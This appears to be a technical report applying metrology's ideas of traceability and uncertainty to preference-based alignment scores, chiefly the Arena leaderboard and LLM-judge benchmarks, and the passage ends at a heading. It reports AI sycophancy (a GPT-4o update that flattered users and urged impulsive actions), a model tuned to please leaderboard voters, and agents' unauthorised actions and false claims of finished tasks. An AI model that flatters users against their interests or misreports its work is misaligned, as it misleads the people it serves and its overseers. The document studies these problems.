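# Traceability for preference-based alignment metrics when the reference standard is uncertain

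## Measurement chains and preference-based alignment scores

A preference-based alignment metric measures how often people, or a language model standing in for them, prefer one AI system's answers to another's. Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as intended, and researchers often support a new alignment method by showing that a model wins a larger percentage of comparisons after training than before. Readers tend to trust this percentage because the test ranks models in roughly the same order as a large public vote. There is much less discussion of why the vote deserves trust and what exactly people are voting on.

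In metrology, the science of measurement, a result has metrological traceability if someone can say which reference it goes back to, through which comparisons, and how much uncertainty each comparison added. Metrologists developed the idea for masses, lengths and voltages, but it applies more widely. In *Metrological Traceability*, a guide from the US national measurement institute NIST, Possolo, Bruce and Watters use a definition of measurement that covers properties of "a material or virtual object". A language model's behaviour may count as such a property.

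### From a shop scale to the kilogram

A customer puts apples on a grocery scale, and it shows 2 pounds. NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* explains how that reading is linked to the national kilogram. A state inspector has tested the scale up to its full capacity of about 30 pounds with field weights, usually pieces of 1, 2 and 5 pounds plus some smaller ones. Field weights wear down and pick up moisture, so the state laboratory periodically compares them with working weights that stay indoors. The laboratory calibrates the working weights against reference weights supplied by NIST, which NIST periodically compares with the national kilogram. Four comparisons therefore connect the scale to the national kilogram, and each adds uncertainty.

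The chain has one more stage above that. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder. Its definition is now based on the Planck constant, a fixed number in physics. Laboratories turn that definition into an actual mass with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. Since March 2023, according to NIST's *Calibration of Mass Standards*, the working kilogram has been an international consensus value. It is 0.007 milligrams less than the mass of the old cylinder, with an uncertainty of 0.020 milligrams, nearly three times the correction. The weight of apples therefore traces back to an agreement among laboratories, which is credible because they publish how far off it might be.

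The terms for the parts of such a chain come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure, which may differ from the quantity an instrument responds to. JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand* gives the example of a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is wanted but which is in a room at 23 °C. The rod has expanded, so even a perfect ruler will give the wrong answer until someone corrects for the temperature. Grocery inspectors have the same problem with frozen shrimp, and they thaw random packages to make sure that customers are not paying for ice. Even a flawless scale would weigh the shrimp and ice together, and further work on the scale would not reveal the mistake.

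JCGM defines calibration as a two-step process. The first step relates the known values of standards to the instrument's readings, including the uncertainties of both, and the second uses that relation to turn later readings into results. If a scale reads 5.02 with a 5-pound test weight on it, the first step records the discrepancy and the second corrects for it in later weighings. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, but that sense plays no part in traceability.) A calibration hierarchy is the full sequence of calibrations from the reference to the final instrument, in which each calibration depends on the outcome of the one before. JCGM's entry *2.40 calibration hierarchy* adds that uncertainty "necessarily increases" along the sequence, so careful work at a later step cannot recover precision lost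 at an earlier one.

A reference standard supplies the accepted values for calibrating something else. JCGM's entry *5.6 reference measurement standard* defines it as the standard designated for calibrating other standards in a given organisation or at a given place. A state laboratory, for example, uses weights from NIST to calibrate its other weights. A reference standard gets its own value only through comparison with a better standard. This chain of comparisons ends at a primary standard, whose value does not come from calibration against another standard of the same quantity.

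JCGM's entry *5.4 primary measurement standard* describes two ways to establish such a standard. People can choose an object by convention, as they did with the old kilogram cylinder, or use a procedure that reaches the value through quantities of other kinds. JCGM's entry *2.8 primary reference measurement procedure* illustrates the second way with a 50-millilitre pipette. A chemist can measure the volume of water it delivers without using a volume standard, by weighing a beaker, emptying the pipette into it, weighing it again and converting the difference to a volume using the density of water.

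Standard uncertainty is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, which puts uncertainties from different sources on a common scale. JCGM's entry *5.1 measurement standard* gives the example of a 1-kilogram standard with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms. That uncertainty is always part of the uncertainty of any result obtained with the standard, though JCGM notes that it is often small compared with the other components. People can often ignore it when measuring mass, but they may not be able to when the reference is made of human opinions.

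JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* defines the term as the property of a result that ties it to a stated reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty.

### Results, not instruments

Under the definition, only measurement results can be traceable, and Possolo and colleagues reject the common practice of calling a scale or a laboratory traceable. Sending an instrument to NIST for calibration is not enough to make its later readings traceable. For every link in the chain, someone must define the property measured, describe the measuring system, state a value with an evaluated uncertainty and specify the reference used at the last calibration. Someone must also run checks showing that both the instrument and the reference were in good order at the relevant times. Whoever provides the result is responsible for supporting the claim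 of traceability, and the user is responsible for judging whether the claim is valid.

An AI benchmark as a whole therefore cannot be traceable to a public vote, although its score for a particular model on a particular date might be.

Traceability also doesn't make a result good enough to use. As Possolo and colleagues point out, it sets no upper limit on uncertainty, whereas most uses do. In NIST's example, an error of a hundredth of a pound costs $10 on truffles at $1,000 a pound. On apples at $2 a pound, it costs two cents, though both weighings can have the same traceability chain. Similarly, a benchmark score with an uncertainty of five percentage points could be traceable and adequate for telling a strong model from a weak one, but too uncertain to be evidence of a two-point improvement.

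Nobody has a unit of alignment, but metrologists already deal with properties that have no unit, such as Mohs hardness. A mineralogist places a specimen on the Mohs scale by checking which of ten reference minerals, from talc to diamond, it scratches and which scratch it. The result is an order, and the distance between two places in it has no meaning. Possolo and colleagues accept that such ordinal values can be traceable, though to a reference "recognized and accepted by the relevant community" and never to the International System of Units. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, still treats ordinal properties as quantities that can be measured.

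Votes are counts, and counting raises a subtler problem. Possolo and colleagues give the example of a technician who finds 63 neutrophils among 100 white blood cells and reports 63 ± 8. The margin covers sampling variation but not the question of what counts as a neutrophil. For that, the technician needs a separate standard, perhaps a collection of images with a list of identifying features. Similarly, before anyone tallies wins between two models, somebody must specify what the models are being compared on.

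### How an alignment method gets its score

Preference came to stand for alignment because of how language models are trained. Developers wanted models to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, but nobody could write those qualities down as a formula to optimise. People could say which of two answers was better, and they could do this faster and more consistently than they could mark a single answer out of ten. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such comparisons, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will choose, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Because both approaches train on preference, the obvious way to test whether training had worked was to ask whether people preferred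 the resulting model's answers. It is then easy to call the preferred model better aligned without noticing that this is a further step.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, report that much current work defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". A vote records what one person liked about one answer, which can differ from the intended behaviour. For example, Song and colleagues note that a chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

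Asking people is also slow and expensive, and a research group with a new training method seldom has thousands of volunteers. The field has therefore built a chain of four links, with a crowd leaderboard at the top and a number in a research paper at the bottom. A crowd leaderboard ranks models using public votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The best known is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

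1. A person types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or declares a tie.
2. Arena fits a statistical model to the accumulated votes and so assigns each AI model a rating, its Arena score.
3. The builders of an automatic preference benchmark, a fixed set of prompts on which a language model (the LLM judge) replaces the voters, run a number of known models through it. They show that the results line up with those models' Arena scores, and on that ground other researchers accept the benchmark.
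4. A research group trains a model with its new method, runs it on the benchmark and publishes the win rate, the share of prompts on which the LLM judge picks the new model's answer over that of a fixed opponent.

The published win rate corresponds to the reading on the grocery scale, the LLM judge and its prompts to the scale, and Arena scores to the reference weights. Whatever the votes are supposed to represent sits above link 1, where a mass chain would have the definition of the kilogram.

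Suppose a paper reports that a new method raised a model's win rate from 30 to 34 per cent. To conclude that the model now behaves more as people intend, a reader must assume that the LLM judge picked the answers voters would have picked for this model and these prompts, that the Arena scores used to validate the judge rank models correctly, and that the votes reflect intended behaviour rather than qualities such as length or charm. The four-point gain has to exceed the combined uncertainty from these assumptions and from sampling only a few hundred prompts, but the paper will typically quantify only the sampling error, which is the smallest part.

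The chain also departs from the metrologist's model in ways that are visible without looking at data. Link 3 is the weakest as a calibration. If the builders show only that two rankings agree, they have compared an instrument with a reference but have not completed the second of JCGM's two steps, because they have no rule for converting a win rate into an Arena score and no uncertainty for the conversion. Link 4 then applies the benchmark to a model that Arena voters have usually never seen, and the calibration may not hold for that model. JCGM also requires anyone who specifies a reference to say when they used it. Arena scores change as votes and competing models arrive, so a claim that a benchmark agrees with Arena is incomplete without a date.

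Published win rates may still be accurate, just as a grocer's scale may be accurate without ever having been inspected. But in both cases, users have no way to know how large the error might be.

### Official interest in a metrology of AI

Scientists and measurement institutes now make complaints of this kind. The Singapore Consensus grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and government bodies who contributed as individuals. It says in its section on metrology that people have only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk assessment, and that current approaches "generally lack standardisation, repeatability, and precision". Song and colleagues single out weak construct validity, which is psychology's term for the shrimp-and-ice problem, where a test fails to capture the abstract thing it is named after.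 They expect better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins and make comparisons between systems more reliable.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, is harsher, calling AI evaluation a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". Perrier counts alignment among the attributes that are at best partly overlapping or ill-defined. Much of physical measurement rests on regularities such as the way lengths add when rods are laid end to end, and nobody has established a similar regularity for alignment.

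National metrology institutes, the bodies that keep each country's measurement standards, have begun to claim a role in AI. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from Britain's NPL, argues that institutes which specialise in traceability "from a primary measurement standard to the point of use" can apply that skill across the life of an AI system. NPL wants to work on how uncertainty propagates through such systems, on data quality and on bias. It concedes that most institutes are unlikely to have in-house expertise on the social side of AI and should find partners for it. What people want from a machine is largely a social question, so alignment falls in the area where the institutes are weakest. NPL's proposal also assumes that there is a primary standard to start from.

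In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has written that many evaluations of AI systems "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. The center discussed automated evaluations with foreign counterparts and industry in San Diego in December 2025 and, in a NIST statement of February 2026, called for international approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, released in August 2026, that helps organisations assemble their own assessments instead of relying on one test for everybody. This may well suit a hospital choosing software, but the results of two such assessments have no shared reference.

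None of these bodies names a primary standard for alignment, and no recognised one appears to exist. NIST runs an online collection of AI metrics and methods under the title of a metrology center, but states that inclusion does not mean endorsement or validation. JCGM allows a primary standard to be established either through a procedure that derives the value from other kinds of quantity or as an object chosen by convention. Arena comes closest to the second. Researchers treat its scores as the accepted values out of habit, although no standards body has designated them.

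## What a preference vote measures

Suppose someone pastes an angry resignation letter into a chatbot and asks whether to send it. One answer praises the letter and fixes two commas, another suggests waiting until morning, and the person votes for the first. Nobody can say what that vote measured without first defining what it was meant to measure, because a traceability chain can be no better than the definition of the quantity at its top.

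The narrowest candidate for the measurand is which answer this voter picked at this moment, and the vote establishes that completely. A broader one is which answer a stated population, such as British adults who use chatbots at work, would pick. Measuring this requires sampling both the people and the things they ask about. The broadest is which answer serves people's considered interests or intentions. The vote is weak evidence of this, since the letter writer may think differently the next day.

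Arena collects votes of the first kind and combines them. When its operators dropped the name LMArena, they described Arena as a platform for evaluating how AI "actually performs in practice", which is a claim about users and tasks in general. Investors also seem to interpret the scores this broadly. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores, and in the same passage described the voters as a community of "model enthusiasts". When a research group reports a win rate validated against Arena as a gain in alignment, it is using the votes as evidence about considered interests. Nobody has collected new data about the broader quantities at any of these steps.

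### From the voters to a population

Arena's voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts. The mix of prompts behind the ranking also changes, even though the ranking keeps its name. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has turned 10 per cent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models since March 2026, and it began counting those votes in May. The prompts for these votes are longer and harder, and more of them concern coding.

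The new votes also had two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a correction for each. Even the narrowest measurand therefore includes effects unrelated to the quality of the answers.

Arena also discards votes. It thins out very common prompts, which was removing about 10 per cent of votes by July 2025, and in September 2025 it began excluding people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These precautions are sensible, but each changes whose preferences the score describes, and Arena did not justify either by reference to a population that the remaining votes should match. The score is also subject to sampling error.

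### Style control

The best-known attempt to separate what voters reward from what they ought to reward is Arena's style control, introduced in 2024. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into scores. Each AI model gets a strength β, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

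Arena finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes, using logistic regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for the style of the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and lists, and γ holds the weight of each difference. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, length gets a large weight, and a model that wins mainly by writing at length gets a lower strength estimate.

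Each difference is expressed as a proportion, the gap between the two answers divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens (word fragments) therefore scores only 0.02 against one of 500, while 40 tokens against 20 scores 0.33. These values are then normalised. Length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times the next largest, which was for lists. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56 per cent of the time.

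The original publication of this work, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the ranks of the models of the day with and without the adjustment:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

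The leader stayed in first place, but two small models that had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell well behind it. The weights also depend on which other variables are in the regression. The weight on lists is 0.111 when length is left out and 0.031 when it is included, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

Li and colleagues note that their data are observational, so they cannot rule out a hidden cause that makes answers both longer and better. For example, an answer to a reasoning question that sets out its working is longer and also more likely to be right. Controlling for length would then underrate a model that gives such answers. They hoped to run randomised trials to check for such causes. They also say that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

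That last admission matters most for traceability. When a technician corrects a steel rod's length from 23 °C to 20 °C, the measurand stays the same and the correction comes from separate experiments on how steel expands. Style control derives its correction from the same votes it corrects, and it changes the measurand from which answer voters pick to which they would pick if the answers had the same length and formatting. Either could be the right thing to measure. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects in its search leaderboard, and it went back to the model without style control there while it studied them.

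In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Google language model to label each model's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. These are raw win rates, so some of the gap may arise because better models also gave more positive answers. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. The Meta model was already controversial. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer can evidently optimize for the narrow measurand directly, and a reader who takes the score as a measure of one of the broader ones will not know that this has happened.

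### When people prefer to be flattered

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't, is harder to adjust for than length or emojis because it lies in the answer's content rather than its visible form.

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The model's training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

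OpenAI had first tested the update on a small group of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their usage and their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, the kind of data Arena collects. The users liked it. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and followed the users' preference. OpenAI conceded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published no figures, described its diagnosis as early and had changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy. It is clearer that, in deciding to release the update, managers treated evidence of what users picked as evidence of what was good for them.

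Later controlled experiments have measured both sides of this gap. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. About two thirds of them imagined being in a dispute in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. The other 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to affirm them or not to. Those who received affirming replies rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back. They also became 25 to 62 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 to 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

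Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, but this did not significantly change how people judged the dispute. An adjustment for tone, like Arena's, would therefore probably leave the effect in place. The design's main weakness is that it compares approval with disapproval and has no neutral condition. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

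One experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles a leaderboard vote. In it, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. A separate group of 391 people rated the sycophantic and neutral AIs about equally on practical information.

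The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, and the time people spent with others did not change. The evidence that flattery harms people over time is therefore weaker than the evidence that they choose it for reasons other than the quality of the advice.

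However, approval does not keep rising with more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to versions told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing false answers, the objective version ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6 per cent and the very sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. Without that pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one version. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 and with the uninstructed one at 4.41, but rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the uninstructed one. The study measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tasks, so nobody in it knowingly preferred a false answer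 to a true one. The instructions also changed the model's manner, not only its willingness to agree.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to people in personal and workplace conflicts. They rated neutral or mildly supportive replies higher than critical ones, but ratings fell when the flattery became heavy. This is compatible with the other studies, which mostly compared a reply that contradicts people with one that doesn't. People seem to dislike contradiction but also to recognize heavy flattery as insincere. If so, subtracting a fixed bonus for flattery would not correct a leaderboard, because the bonus depends on how flattering each model already is. The size of the bonus on Arena is unknown, since none of these experiments used Arena's votes, and many of Arena's prompts are about code, where a reply has fewer chances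 to flatter the user's self-image.

### Why more votes don't settle it

JCGM defines definitional uncertainty as the component of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand", the quantity being measured. It notes that this component sets the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. For example, a metre-long steel rod grows by about 0.012 millimetres per degree Celsius. If a customer asks for its length without giving a temperature, and the rod might be anywhere between 15 and 25 °C, the answer is uncertain over a range of 0.12 millimetres, however accurate the ruler is.

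The question "Which model do people prefer?" leaves open which people are voting, what they ask the models, whether a longer answer deserves credit for its length, and whether voters should decide at once or after a week. In the 2024 data, Grok-2-mini ranked 6th or 18th on the same votes, depending only on how style was treated. Another million votes would have made each rank more precise but would not have brought the two closer together.

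With independent sources of error, the combined standard uncertainty of a score is

u = √(u_def² + s²/n)

where u_def is the definitional part, n the number of votes and s the spread that a single vote contributes. Suppose the definitional part is 10 rating points and sampling adds another 10, for a total of about 14. Four times as many votes would bring the total down to 11.2, and a hundred times as many to 10.05. It never goes below 10. Meanwhile the published margin, if it covers only sampling, shrinks from 10 points to 1, and the score looks far more certain than it is.

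Only a fuller definition can reduce u_def. JCGM notes that any change in the descriptive detail leads to a different definitional uncertainty, and Arena has in effect been adding detail by splitting its leaderboard. For example, it now has a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5 per cent of the total. Each result therefore applies to a narrower question. In October 2026 Arena also launched an Alignment Index. It uses sessions in which models work as agents to track failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. The need for a separate index suggests that the preference votes did not already measure alignment.

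### What kind of scale the scores form

The regression uses only differences in strength, so adding 100 to every model's β would leave every predicted vote unchanged. The zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as good as another. But a gap of 0.4 in β predicts that the stronger model will win about 60 per cent of its comparisons, wherever the two models are on the scale. This prediction holds only for the mix of voters and prompts used to fit the regression.

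Giving each model one number also assumes a strict form of transitivity. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at the same odds, A must beat C at 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent of the time. Real voters' combined preferences may not follow this rule, even when each voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The regression would give all three models the same score and predict an even split for each pair. An analyst could detect the problem by comparing predicted and actual results for each pair, but a reader who sees only the scores could not.

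### Can a procedure serve as the standard?

Even a precisely defined vote might not qualify as a reference standard. In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) raise a similar objection about hospital laboratories, where the international standard ISO 17511 governs how calibrator values trace back to a reference. Developers of medical AI often train and test their systems on labels that experts have agreed on. Li and Plebani accept that such labels may be needed to define what a system should predict, but write that the labels are "not automatically higher-order reference standards". Three pathologists who agree on a diagnosis have not compared it with anything better established than their own judgement.

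For a similar reason, Li and Plebani object to treating curated datasets as standards. A certified reference material, such as a serum sample with a known cholesterol concentration, has an assigned value with a stated uncertainty, and laboratories transfer that value to their instruments by calibration. A dataset can be clean and thoroughly documented and still have no such value to transfer. Its records let an auditor reconstruct how a system reached its output, but Li and Plebani distinguish this audit trail from a chain of calibrations. They allow that ISO 17511's principles may apply where software directly estimates a quantity, and that a label can count as a reference if a higher-order measurement procedure assigned its value. They don't discuss preference votes, but if their argument holds for panels of specialists, it should also hold for votes from anonymous volunteers.

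Rockwell hardness is defined by the procedure used to measure it. On the C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with a light load, then a heavy one, then the light one again, and records how much deeper the cone sits than it did under the first light load. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 millimetres of added depth. *Rockwell Hardness*, by Low, Gettings and colleagues, states that this hardness is not a fundamental physical property and that no independent method of measuring it exists. A test with a different cone or load would measure a different quantity.

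Hardness results can still be traceable. NIST certifies steel blocks at nominal values of 25, 45 and 63 on the Rockwell C scale, using a primary machine whose force and displacement measurements are traceable to SI units, and users calibrate their own machines with the blocks. The diamond cone also needs control. *Measurement Traceability of NIST Standard Rockwell Diamond Indenters*, by Song, Low and colleagues, describes how the cone's dimensions help establish the scale. Quality Digest reports that before NIST issued its own blocks, it compared those of American manufacturers and found that the harder ones disagreed by as much as a point.

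A quantity defined entirely by a procedure can therefore be measured traceably. By analogy, Arena could define preference as the outcome of a written protocol, and a score could be traceable to that protocol. Li and Plebani's objection still applies to what the protocol would have to contain. NIST can check the force and the cone separately, without measuring any hardness. The corresponding parts for Arena are the voters and their prompts, which change from month to month. Counting more votes does not show that this month's voters are equivalent to last month's.

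An engineer also can't predict how long a gear will last from its hardness alone. Somebody has to wear out gears and see how their lifetimes relate to their hardness. A preference score defined by procedure would need similar studies before anyone could cite it as evidence about people's considered interests. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is an early example, though it covers only personal advice.

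## How a crowd leaderboard assigns its values

Arena publishes a score and a margin of error for each model, and builders of automatic benchmarks use the scores as reference values. How much they can rely on the scores depends on how Arena calculates them from votes and which errors the margin leaves out.

### From votes to scores

Arena reports the strengths from its Bradley–Terry model on a scale borrowed from chess ratings. If R_A and R_B are the Arena scores of models A and B, then

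P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the stronger model wins. It should win 64 per cent of the time with a lead of 100 points and 51.4 per cent of the time with a lead of 10 points. One unit of the strength β used earlier is about 174 points.

If there are only two models, and A wins 60 battles and B wins 40, the scores must predict a 60 per cent win rate for A, so the formula gives A a lead of 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, no set of scores reproduces every pair's record exactly, so Arena picks the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. In the plain version of this fit, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A model that wins half its battles against strong opponents therefore scores higher than one that wins half against weak opponents, even if the two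 have never faced each other.

The formula does not account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If A has 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties against B, this method gives A a lead of 147 points, while dropping the ties gives a lead of 191. Both methods are reasonable, and Arena has suggested dropping ties as an alternative, but scores computed by different methods are not comparable.

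The votes determine only the differences between scores, so Arena also has to set one model's score itself. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues describe, Arena assigns a score of 1,114 to Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model.

### Where the margin comes from

Until July 2025, Arena estimated its margins by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a random sample of the real votes, allowing duplicates, and refitted the scores to see how much each one moved. Arena then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same margins with far less computation.

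A simplified case shows roughly how large the margins should be. If a model plays n battles against evenly matched opponents whose scores are known exactly, the standard uncertainty of its win rate is 0.5/√n. Near even odds, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the standard uncertainty of the score is about 347/√n. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, which gives ±12.6 points for 2,906 votes and ±2.5 points for 72,099 votes.

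In September 2026, Arena's actual margins for models with those numbers of votes were ±11 and ±4. The first is smaller than the estimate, probably because tied votes add less variance than wins and losses. The second is larger, perhaps because the opponents' scores are also uncertain and because Arena weights its votes. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to common kinds of battle so that heavily used models don't dominate the fit. Arena acknowledges that this widens the margins and leaves more models tied in the ranking.

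### A lead of two points

For the week ending 6 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with a score of 1507 ± 5, based on 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, at its high setting, was second with 1505 ± 4, based on 72,099 votes. The figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that warns readers to treat models within the margin of error as tied.

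If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin for the difference is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points. Fable 5 therefore led by 2 ± 6.4 points, so it could be slightly weaker than the other model. A true lead of 2 points would mean a win rate of only 50.3 per cent. Using only direct battles between the two models, Arena would need about 116,000 votes, with no ties, to distinguish that rate from an even match.

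The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the two models share many opponents. If one opponent's score is too high, both models get too much credit for beating it. Errors that push both scores the same way cancel in the difference, so the true margin of error on the difference may be less than 6.4. Anyone with the votes can calculate it, but the two published margins alone are not enough.

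The tenth model that week scored 1492 ± 5. Its gap of 15 ± 7.1 points from the leader is probably real, but it corresponds to an expected win rate of only 52.2 per cent for the leader in battles between the two. A reader comparing first place with tenth could easily imagine a much bigger difference.

By 22 November the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1527, ahead of another Gemini 4 model with 1520. That gap predicts a win rate of 51 per cent for the leader. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 had lost only 3 and 2 points since September but had dropped to sixth and seventh, mainly because stronger models had arrived. Scores are therefore better than ranks for a benchmark builder who needs reference values from different dates.

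A margin for each model also doesn't show how likely the leader is to be the best. When many models have close scores, the one ranked first has probably had some luck. The study *The Leaderboard Lottery* simulated a different leaderboard that uses fixed test questions, and found that the reported winner was actually the best model between 0 and 58 per cent of the time. Between 8 and 35 models could plausibly have been the best. A simulation of Arena's votes showed the same kind of instability.

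### What the fit assumes

Arena's margins describe the sampling error in its scores, assuming the Bradley–Terry model is right. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether Arena meets that model's conditions, using several sources that covered about 2 million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and started the study after noticing that one of its models seemed to get few battles.

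The fit needs an unbiased sample of battles, but it doesn't need the same number for every model. Singh and colleagues found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3 per cent. These are peaks on single days and not averages. A model with ten times as many votes gets a margin about three times narrower, but its score isn't biased upwards merely because it has more votes. (More battles also give a company more data to train on, and Singh and colleagues tested that advantage separately.)

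Unequal sampling does more damage if the models' relative strengths change. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model good at Russian would have gained from this, but only if Arena was still showing it to voters.

The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first type but only 20 per cent on the second. Most battles used the first type in the first half of the simulation and the second type in the second half. When D stayed for both halves, B's later losses to D counted against B. When D retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided those losses, which changed the final order of the four models. The researchers chose these win rates, and real models probably differ less sharply between tasks. The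 simulation therefore shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement has distorted Arena's.

According to Singh and colleagues, Arena had cut the sampling of 205 of the 243 models to almost nothing without telling their developers, although its public code listed only 47 models as retired. At least 9 models must be in both groups, since the two numbers add up to 252, so between 158 and 196 of the retirements were unlisted. Open models were retired somewhat more often (88 to 89 per cent) than proprietary ones (80 per cent).

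The comparisons also have to connect all the models. If the models fall into two groups that have never been compared with each other, the votes contain no information about which group is stronger. If the groups have been compared but one has won every battle between them, the fit has no finite solution. In another simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, Singh and colleagues recovered the correct order when every model could be paired with every other one, but got four of the seven places wrong when they restricted the pairings.

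They did not show that Arena's real network had become disconnected. Old battles can still connect models after one of them retires, and Arena said in August 2025 that its scores include battles against models no longer on the leaderboard. These battles keep the network connected, but they don't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts.

### Publishing only the best score

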